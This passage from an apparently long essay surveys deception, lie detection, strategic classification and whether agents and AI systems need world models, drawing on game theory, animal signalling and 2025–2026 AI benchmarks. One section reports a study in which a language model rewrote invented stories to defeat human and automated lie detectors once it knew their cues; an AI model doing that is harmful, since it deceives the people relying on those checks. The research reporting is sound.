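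Prey that dodge erratically, like the desert rodents that Moore and colleagues studied, may get the same protection as the coin-flipper. A pursuer can learn to intercept an animal that always turns left, but it can't predict which way a random dodge will go. The prey doesn't have to work out what the pursuer expects, but it does need sensible odds for each direction, because some turns lead towards cover and others into the open. Similarly, the player in the first game should pick A one time in five rather than half the time.

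### Tit-for-tat and its successors

When players meet repeatedly, an opponent has time to learn the rule, and the rule can respond to what the opponent does. The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between computer programs that researchers had submitted for this game. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won the first tournament and won again among 62 programs in the second, even though the entrants knew about its earlier win.

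Knowing the rule hardly helps an opponent harm a tit-for-tat player. A tit-for-tat player may score 0 once, but can score 0 again only after scoring 5 in between. Over 200 rounds they score at least 199, just 1 point less than they could guarantee by always defecting. An opponent who knows the rule and expects a long game does best to cooperate, so being predictable helps the tit-for-tat player here.

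If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake happens to stop them. In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of strategies with such mistakes and found that win-stay, lose-shift could outperform tit-for-tat. A player using it repeats the last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. When two such players meet and one makes a mistake, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. But win-stay, lose-shift is easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. Against someone who always defects, the player alternates between scoring 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 per round, half of what always defecting would guarantee.

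The winner also depends on who else enters. A more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It came 24th in the second, where some programs tested for leniency and exploited it. In a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton took the top places with a group of programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some of them then sacrificed their own scores to raise their teammates'.

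In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that can extort an opponent. An extortioner can, for example, ensure that their average score exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's does. An opponent who only adjusts their play to raise their own score ends up always cooperating. The extortioner then averages about 3.7 points and the opponent 1.9, when both could have had 3. An opponent who understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Tit-for-tat players avoid extortion without understanding it, because their average score stays level with the other player's, but against a determined extortioner both get only about 1 point a round.

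### Races without an equilibrium

A coin flip can protect a player who needs to hide their own choice, but it doesn't help an animal that has to interpret another's signal. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) simulates this problem with a game, using the example of a female bird that has to decide how much effort *x* to put into breeding when a male is present. Her payoff is *x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 0.5. The male's payoff is *x*, so he always gains when she puts in more effort.

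If males could have only one appearance, females settled at an effort of 0.5. With two or more possible appearances, there was no stable outcome, and females usually put in more effort than was good for them. Natural selection can't correct a female's response to an appearance that no male currently has, so mutations change that response at random. Eventually a male is born with an appearance that triggers too much effort, and his descendants spread. Females then evolve resistance to that appearance, while their responses to unused appearances keep drifting.

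When Enquist and colleagues replaced the female's list of separate responses with a small neural network, which generalises from familiar appearances to new ones, manipulation decreased but didn't stop. Giving the network more receptors made it easier to manipulate on average. Extra receptors can help an animal tell things apart, but they also give a deceiver more to stimulate. This complicates Sterelny's case for robust tracking, in which additional cues make deception harder.

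An experiment on fruit flies suggests that such races happen in nature. William Rice let males evolve for 30 to 40 generations while preventing females from doing so. The males became better at mating with females that had already mated, and females exposed to them died at a higher rate.

### Catching a liar with one cue

Sterelny predicted that rules of thumb would fail with liars. A meta-analysis of 24,483 people found that their ordinary judgement was only four percentage points better than guessing at detecting lies. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a single-cue rule. They asked people to rate how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else, because truthful accounts of an event tend to be more detailed.

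| Studies | Judges | Material | Correct, using detail alone | Correct, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 338 in three groups | written alibis | 65–67% | 50–52%, using any cues |
| 6 | 4 interviewers | 44 live interviews | 79% | none |
| 8 | 146 in two groups | transcripts | 59% | 54%, using four cues |
| 9 | 405 in two groups | transcripts | 66% | 59%, using four cues |

The percentages for the alibis come from averaging several people's ratings of each statement, so one person judging alone might do worse. In the live interviews, the interviewers followed a fixed rule of believing anyone who scored at least six out of ten for detail. They correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. The choice of cue mattered, because when another group rated how much speakers avoided eye contact, which many people take as a sign of lying, liars and honest people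 got nearly the same scores.

The benefit of ignoring the other cues is less certain than the benefit of using detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the last comparison with 549 people. Judges who used only detail were right 67% of the time with an explicit cut-off and 62.4% without one, while judges who used four cues were right 64.2% of the time. Part of the original advantage may therefore come from giving judges a cut-off.

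None of these liars knew that the judges were looking at detail. Verschuere and colleagues had instructed them to lie. The researchers warn that liars with more to lose might add details to seem credible.

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested what happens when the cue is known. They took 243 true and 262 invented stories about personal events and had a language model reword the invented ones. One version of the instructions explained that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. Another described a program that classifies stories by their words and phrases, and listed the program's ten most important features.

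| Invented stories reworded to fool | How often a true story scores higher for detail than an invented one | Stories the program classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (original wording) | 58% | 64% |
| people judging detail | 50% | 63% |
| the program | 61% | 51% |

Each method's accuracy fell to about chance when stories were reworded to fool it, but not when they were reworded to fool the other method. Although the program used 321 features, it was no better protected than the human judges against a deceiver who knew the method. An investigator who used both methods might catch a liar who had prepared for only one, although Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test stories reworded to fool both at once.

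Sterelny's claim that a simple rule can't catch a liar therefore holds only for liars who know the rule and can easily adapt to it.

### Charging for deception

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that admits children partly by how many books their parents own, because this number predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can improve their child's chance of admission by buying books they don't read.

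Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes their features if they would gain more from acceptance than they would lose by making the change. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before the change.

A decision-maker can sometimes counter inflated scores just by raising the pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people with a score of 50 or more deserve to pass, but the decision-maker raises the mark to 52 to keep out those who would inflate a lower score. If people will go to the trouble of gaining two extra points but not three, someone with 49 gives up and every decision is correct. However, people with 50 or 51, who deserved to pass anyway, now have to go to the trouble of gaining the missing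 points.

With several features, the Jury also has to decide which ones to use. Suppose the cost of a change is just the extra expense of the new features:

cost of change = max(0, *g*(new features) − *g*(old features))

Here *g* is how expensive a set of features is to have. Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can then do as well as possible by accepting everyone whose *g* is above some threshold, however complicated the real difference between good and bad candidates is. The rule doesn't use features that anyone can change for free. If books were free, a family with 20 could match one with 200, so no rule could use books to tell the two apart.

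The result doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a feature that is hard to change may have little to do with merit. It also depends on assumptions about how hard features are to change. Without those assumptions, finding a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable.

A test of the idea used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Spammers can easily change the number of words in a message, but removing a link or phone number defeats the message's purpose. A threshold based on rough guesses at how hard each feature is to change beat a standard classifier once simulated spammers changed their messages even a little to avoid detection, including when the guesses were partly wrong.

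### When do more cues help?

An example with invented numbers compares adding cues with choosing one that is harder to fake. Half of all applicants are qualified, and acceptance is worth 2 to every applicant. Three of the cues cost 0.8 each to fake, and a fourth costs 2.4. Each cue occurs naturally in 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, independently of the others. Applicants who know the rule fake the required cues they lack if the total cost is below 2.

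| Rule for accepting an applicant | Correct decisions, secret rule | Correct decisions, known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has one particular cheap cue | 90% | 50% |
| Has at least two of the three cheap cues | 97% | 50% |
| Has all three cheap cues | 86% | 86% |
| Has the expensive cue | 90% | 90% |

When the rule is secret, taking a majority of three cues is the most accurate method, as expected from statistics. Once applicants know the rule, it is worthless, because even someone with no cues can buy two for 1.6. Requiring all three raises the cost to 2.4 for an applicant with none, which deters most unqualified applicants. However, 27% of unqualified applicants already have at least one cue and can afford the rest.

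More cues therefore protect the decision-maker if faking them all is not worthwhile for the deceiver. They may also help if a deceiver doesn't know which cues count, or if faking one spoils another, as when a liar's added details give an investigator more to check. The bird that could switch from colour to smell benefited instead from the mimics having copied only the colour. In the table, relying on one hard-to-fake cue works better than using all three easily faked ones, and the rule is as simple as take-the-best. Take-the-best ranks cues by how well they predicted in the past, while this rule also depends on how hard they are to fake.

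Animals may do something similar. Enquist and colleagues mention unpublished observations that the colours cichlid fish show early in a fight vary greatly between related species. The tail-beating and mouth-wrestling that come later vary little, perhaps because they accurately reveal a rival's strength.

### A test with real money

Organisations often try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret, but people can learn a rule from leaks or from the decisions themselves. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested making the rules public in Kenya, where many lenders use an applicant's phone records to decide on a loan. The experiment included 1,557 people who had installed an app that recorded their phone use.

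The researchers first measured how easily people could fake each behaviour by paying them to change one at a time, for example 3 shillings for each text sent. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication easier than incoming. They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as high earners. The app used two rules, each based on three features. One came from a standard statistical method, and the other allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour.

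| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates faking |
|---|---|---|
| Per outgoing call | +0.63¢ | +0.54¢ |
| Per outgoing text | −0.40¢ | −0.11¢ |
| Per incoming text | +0.07¢ | not used |
| Per evening text | not used | −0.12¢ |
| Typical error, rule hidden | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Typical error, rule disclosed | $3.87 | $3.66 |

The second rule used no more cues than the first but did better after disclosure, mainly because it relied less on outgoing texts. Averaged over three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity), the first rule's error after disclosure was $4.93 and the second's was $4.31. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), a revised version of the study, estimates that disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 17% and that of the other rules by 6%. For income, though, both rules started from very weak cues. Phone use explained only about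 2% of the differences between people, and the comparison after disclosure is based on 165 weekly observations.

The designer of a simple rule like this has the difficult task of modelling how people will respond before choosing the cues. Björkegren and colleagues needed a large experiment to do this, but they also found that experts' guesses about how hard each behaviour was to fake correlated well with the experiment's measurements (0.75). That difficulty can change over time. For example, writing a convincing false story once took some skill, but anyone with a language model can now produce one in seconds.

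## Does an agent need a world model to act well across many tasks?

The loan rule in Kenya could work without a model of the applicants because its designers had already done the modelling. Several theorems address whether an agent with many different tasks can also manage without its own model.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) analysed regulators, which act to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes vary less.

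Suppose a greenhouse controller can heat, open a window or do nothing, and in cold weather it sometimes heats and sometimes doesn't. If these choices lead to different temperatures, the controller isn't yet as good as possible, because it could make temperatures less varied overall by changing how often it makes each choice. If they lead to the same temperature, alternating achieves nothing, and a simpler controller would stick to one. The simplest of the best controllers therefore takes one fixed action in each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between states and actions a model of the system.

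This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". The correspondence can also be trivial. In a cellar that stays at the same temperature whatever the weather, the simplest optimal controller does nothing, and by this definition its inactivity is a model of the weather. Even the greenhouse controller's list of responses can't be used to predict tomorrow's temperature, so it is more like an ant's detection system than a world model.

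Later work offers little support for the slogan. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the good regulator theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that applies to every good regulator, but only by allowing trivial models. It also treats a model as an interpretation an observer may adopt, not as a property of the regulator alone.

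Conant and Ashby also called regulation by correcting errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. A cow in an icy draught does better, because its skin senses the cold and it warms its blood before the blood's temperature drops. The gaze heuristic is regulation by correcting errors, since the outfielder changes speed after the angle of gaze has drifted. But these small errors don't matter if the outfielder still reaches the ball.

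### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that robots could do without a central model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Many earlier robots had built a map from their sensor readings and planned a route before setting off, so a moved chair could spoil the plan. Brooks connected sensing to action more directly, in layers. In one robot, the first layer steered away from nearby objects, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. The robot used the world as its own model, sensing a chair again instead of remembering where it was.

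Some critics thought Brooks rejected all representations. A historical review of his work, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later response. His main target was the assumption that a robot needs an objective inventory of the things around it, which it identifies and tracks over time.

The robots showed that a machine can get around an office without such an inventory. However, avoiding a chair depends mostly on where the chair is now, so a robot can look again instead of relying on memory. When it chooses between the lift and the stairs, it can't see in advance what would happen if it took the lift, so looking again can't replace a prediction.

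### Coping with changes in the environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions even when its environment changes. They describe the environment as a set of variables, some of which cause others. The agent may observe some of these variables before it makes a decision. The decision doesn't affect the variables, but how good it is depends on them.

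Suppose a gardener has to decide, without inspecting a rose bed, whether to spray it. Spraying is worthwhile if the bed is more likely than not to have mildew. Mildew affects 30% of beds. Damp soil encourages it, and if all the beds were damp, 40% would have mildew. Moss also grows on damp soil but has no effect on mildew.

The theorem covers local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the values of the others. Examples are making all the soil damp or covering it all with moss. It also covers mixtures, in which a change happens with some probability. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions.

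Now suppose someone infects a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the beds with mildew. The share with mildew becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.3

This passes one half when *q* is about 29%, so a gardener who always decides well starts spraying at that point. An observer who sees the switch can work out the original 30%. If all the soil is damp, the gardener switches at about 17%, which implies a mildew rate of 40%. If someone covers the beds with moss instead, the gardener still switches at 29%. The observer can tell from these decisions that damp soil affects mildew and moss doesn't. A gardener who knew only that moss and mildew tend to occur together could have got this wrong.

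Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision under every local intervention and every mixture of them, then in almost all environments an observer can recover a complete causal model from its decisions. The model includes every variable that affects how good the decisions are, even those the agent never observes. Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem also allows for regret, the amount by which the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible. When the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

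This is a demanding standard, because the agent has to cope with changes to all the variables, including ones it can't see. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model. The theorem also doesn't cover decisions that affect the environment, so it doesn't apply to a robot that has to take several steps to reach a goal.

### Goals with many steps

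In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue different goals in a fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

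The simplest goals are to reach a particular state at the next step or to reach it eventually. More complex goals require several of these subgoals in order, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also allow alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, could either repair a machine step by step or fetch an engineer.

The agent's failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

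A robot with only two states, inside and outside a building, shows how to extract a model from an agent's choices. When it pushes a sticky door from inside, it gets out 70% of the time, and it can always get back in. An experimenter who doesn't know the 70% probability gives the robot goals that amount to bets. For each goal, the robot's first action commits it to getting out either at most *k* times in ten attempts or more than *k* times.

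| *k* | Chance of getting out at most *k* times | Chance of getting out more than *k* times | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

As the experimenter raises *k*, a perfect robot switches bets at 7. The procedure then estimates the probability as

(7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65

The experimenter needs only the robot's first action in each case, and can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

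A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse of two bets if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which makes the estimate less precise. Deeper goals compensate for this. A goal of ten attempts has a depth of 21, because each attempt involves two subgoals (pushing the door and getting the required result) and the first action adds one more.

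| Attempts | Depth of goal | Estimate from a perfect robot | Possible estimates from a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.695 | 0.675 to 0.715 |

For a true probability *p* and goals of depth *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can therefore give the same guarantee as a perfect agent, but only if it keeps that rate on goals about ten times as deep.

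The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth up to 50, but only slightly lower, at 0.031, when the maximum depth was 600. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

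### Why one step is not enough

Nothing similar holds for an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead. If the robot has to be outside one step from now, it only needs to know that pushing the door is more likely to get it out than waiting. It would push whether the door opened 10% of the time or 90%. Take-the-best likewise uses the order of the cues but not their exact validities.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals. For instance, if all actions in an environment have the same effects, all choices are equally good, whatever the probabilities are.

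### What this means for the dispute

These results partly support both accounts. An agent can do a narrow task such as catching fly balls without a model, and Brooks's robots could wander without predicting much. But an agent that performs well on many long sequences of goals must have learned a lot about what its actions do. This supports Sterelny's emphasis on representations that can guide many actions.

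It gives less support to his claim that hostility drives the evolution of such representations. Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could replace explanations of advanced cognition that appeal to social complexity, since their goals involve a single agent with no rivals. This goes too far, because the theorem doesn't explain why animals came to need competence at so many goals, and predators and rivals could be part of the reason.

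Gigerenzer's school could reply that a large enough toolbox of heuristics might handle all these goals, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But if such a toolbox met the required standard, an observer could extract the transition probabilities from its choices, so the heuristics together would contain the model. Richens and colleagues note that people also deal with new situations using quick heuristics, and that deliberate planning isn't always desirable.

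The theorem also doesn't favour complex models when data are scarce. It implies that an agent that can't learn the transition probabilities accurately can't be reliably competent at many deep goals, whatever method it uses. Such an agent may still do best with a simple rule, whose low variance can outweigh its bias.

### Containing a model and planning with it

Two versions of the robot with the sticky door could make the same choices in different ways. One stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate the better bet each time. The other looks up the bet for each *k* in a table, without calculating anything. The experimenter would extract the same estimate from both, so both contain a model in the theorem's sense, although only the first uses it to plan.

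The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose someone oils the door and it now opens 90% of the time. The first robot can replace one number and immediately choose the right bets. The second has to change 20 entries in its table for bets on 100 attempts, one for each *k* from 70 to 89.

The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain enough information for someone else to build a model, not that the agent itself uses that information to predict anything, a limitation Richens and colleagues state explicitly. A table of answers becomes impractical as goals get deeper, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast. An agent with limited memory is therefore likely to store the information more compactly, but the proof doesn't depend on this argument about memory. Researchers have to look inside an artificial agent to find out how it stores what it knows.

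Developers sometimes give the theorem more weight than this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models, to argue for training language models to simulate agents' environments. A separate simulator may well be useful, but the theorem equally suggests that a capable enough agent without one already has the information. The term "world model" adds to the confusion because, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict how an environment will change.

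The extracted model can also omit causes that matter under new conditions. If two things always change together, an agent may achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which causes the other. It would need that knowledge if someone changed one of them independently, as in the gardener's case. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to act well under many changes to its environment than to achieve many goals in a fixed one.

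### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two bets by flipping a coin and still meet the standard, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough to recover a model from agents that don't randomise.

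In the extension to hidden states, an agent that sees nothing can achieve a goal without knowing it, because it can eventually reach any state by moving at random. It still has to know the transition probabilities to choose the right bet, because the goals refer to the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. Animals face this time pressure when they hunt or flee.

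*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent perform well on average across a set of bets. If the better side of a bet has an 80% chance and the other 20%, an agent that falls 3% short of the best possible result picks the wrong side 4% of the time, so its choices still give a lot of information about which side is more likely. When the agent can't see the true state, it also needs a form of memory. For example, a robot that heard someone lock the door has to remember this if it affects which bet is better.

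But the agent only has to make the distinctions that the bets test. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect record on these bets doesn't generally show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, knowing how often pushing and waiting work doesn't settle whether waiting would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed.

### Rare dangers and opponents who adapt

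The theorems also leave out some of the situations that matter most to Sterelny. Because a competent agent can ignore differences between rare events, it may not learn much about unusual dangers. In bets on ten attempts, a perfect agent makes the same choices for an event with a probability of 1 in 50 as for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The 2025 theorem also assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other. This excludes death, so the theorem doesn't cover a cockroach deciding whether to run from a toad.

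An opponent who learns doesn't fit either setting. An opponent with a fixed strategy can count as part of the environment, but one who adapts changes the transition probabilities in response to what the agent does. A liar does this by studying which stories people believe and adjusting the next one accordingly. The 2024 theorem allows the environment to change, but only in ways that don't depend on the agent's decisions. Even so, acting well against an adaptive opponent doesn't always require a model. In matching pennies, a player can do it by flipping a coin.

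## Do current AI systems rely on world models or on collections of heuristics?

Richens and colleagues' theorem leaves open how a capable agent stores what it knows about its environment. A neural network might hold something like a compact map, or thousands of narrow rules that each cover a few situations, which researchers often call a bag of heuristics. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a network does, so its designers can't just look up which it has learned.

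### Three kinds of test

Researchers can look for a world model in a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict some feature of the world from those numbers. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. The network was trained only on lists of moves, but probes could predict from its activity which player's piece was on each square.

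A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the internal activity and see how the output changes. When Li's group altered the numbers that represented a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

The other test is to change the environment. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a network that had learned from records of New York taxi journeys how to give directions. Its routes usually worked, but the street map they implied was incoherent, and the network failed when it had to take detours. The same year, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models did arithmetic using many narrow rules rather than a general method. A rule might apply only when the answer falls within a certain range.

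These early findings come from small networks or from language models now several generations old. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports growing evidence for world models from all three kinds of test. But for models of other people's beliefs, which matter most for catching liars, it finds extensive behavioural evidence and few studies of the internal mechanisms. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) adds some causal evidence that language models have specialised mechanisms for reasoning about beliefs.

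### What does a network carry over to a new task?

A network might do well on the task it was trained for without learning much that would help with another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a little data on a new task and examining how they generalised from it.

The simplest case was a world of five positions in a line. A network learned to predict legal sequences of moves, starting from position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers then gave the network a new task, in which each sequence had a label of 0 or 1 that depended only on its final position. If the network relies on positions, it should give both sequences the same label, even if it was shown the label for only one of them. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end at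 different positions.

Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 small sets of random labels, and did the same for Othello, where the label depended on the board. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative answer.

| Network and task | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older design), five positions | 0.78 | 0.92 |
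| Transformer, five positions | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, Othello, no earlier training on the game | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The top prediction for the next move from a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, was legal about 90% of the time in Othello and always legal in the line task. But training on Othello did not lead the transformer to use the state of the board when learning new tasks. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They seem to have kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

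This is compatible with Li's findings, because a network can track the state of the board while playing without relying on it to learn something else. The difference matters in practice because the networks that scored better on Vafa's test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

### Kepler or Newton?

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force of gravity:

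*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different, incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison program that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

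This comparison put the transformer at a disadvantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could learn very little about mass from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the recovered formula was still wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

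What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they received as input. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that a probe could predict from a network's internal activity.

| Past positions the network can see | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately. Some arithmetic suggests why. A Newtonian forecast from two positions is approximately

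next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If each recorded position has an independent error of one unit, the first two terms alone produce an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 units. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of this error.

Each network has a model of the orbit, but the two models should remain accurate under different changes. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new course, the Newtonian network could restart its predictions from two new positions, while an ellipse fitted mostly to earlier positions would be wrong. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the mechanism to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

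### Can language models plan without familiar words?

The Othello and orbit networks were small and specialised. For large language models, researchers have mostly had to rely on studying their behaviour. One way to tell planning from recall is to remove the words that make an example familiar.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck or rearranging stacks of blocks. A second version of the problems replaced every name, such as "drive", with a random string of characters, so that the names no longer carried meaning. This change makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

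| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's performance evidently depended on the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly did. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle from its structure alone, so memory may have helped. But on the four types of problem it never recognised, it solved 134 with random strings and 141 with normal names. Some models' plans had hundreds of steps, and a separate program checked every step.

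Gemini 3.1 Pro can therefore plan with a world model it is given. The problem descriptions listed every action and its effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI model can work these out for itself.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and language models explore 43 small grid worlds with no goal or instructions. Participants then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or reach a target arrangement. People did better than all five models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. People often restarted a world and repeated their actions, apparently to test an idea, whereas Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to keep an inferred rule after new evidence contradicted it.

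The comparison favoured people somewhat, because each model had one attempt at a problem and the human score was the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts. The models also date from 2025, and a similar but harder test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much has changed since. Players face unfamiliar turn-based games and must discover the rules and the goal. To score 100%, a system has to complete every level in no more moves than a human baseline.

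| Date (2026) | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard set-up | semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard set-up | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, writing the rules as a program | public | 95.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept | semi-private | 99.9% |

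R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how two slightly later models failed. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reviewed 160 recorded games and found that the most common problem was "true local effect, false world model". In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it failed to infer that it should rotate the container before dipping it. The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout.

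In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write their theory of each game as a program. The model checks whether the program reproduces what has happened so far, revises it if it doesn't, and plans by running it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without any change to the network. Here the world model is code outside the network, and anyone can read and test that code.

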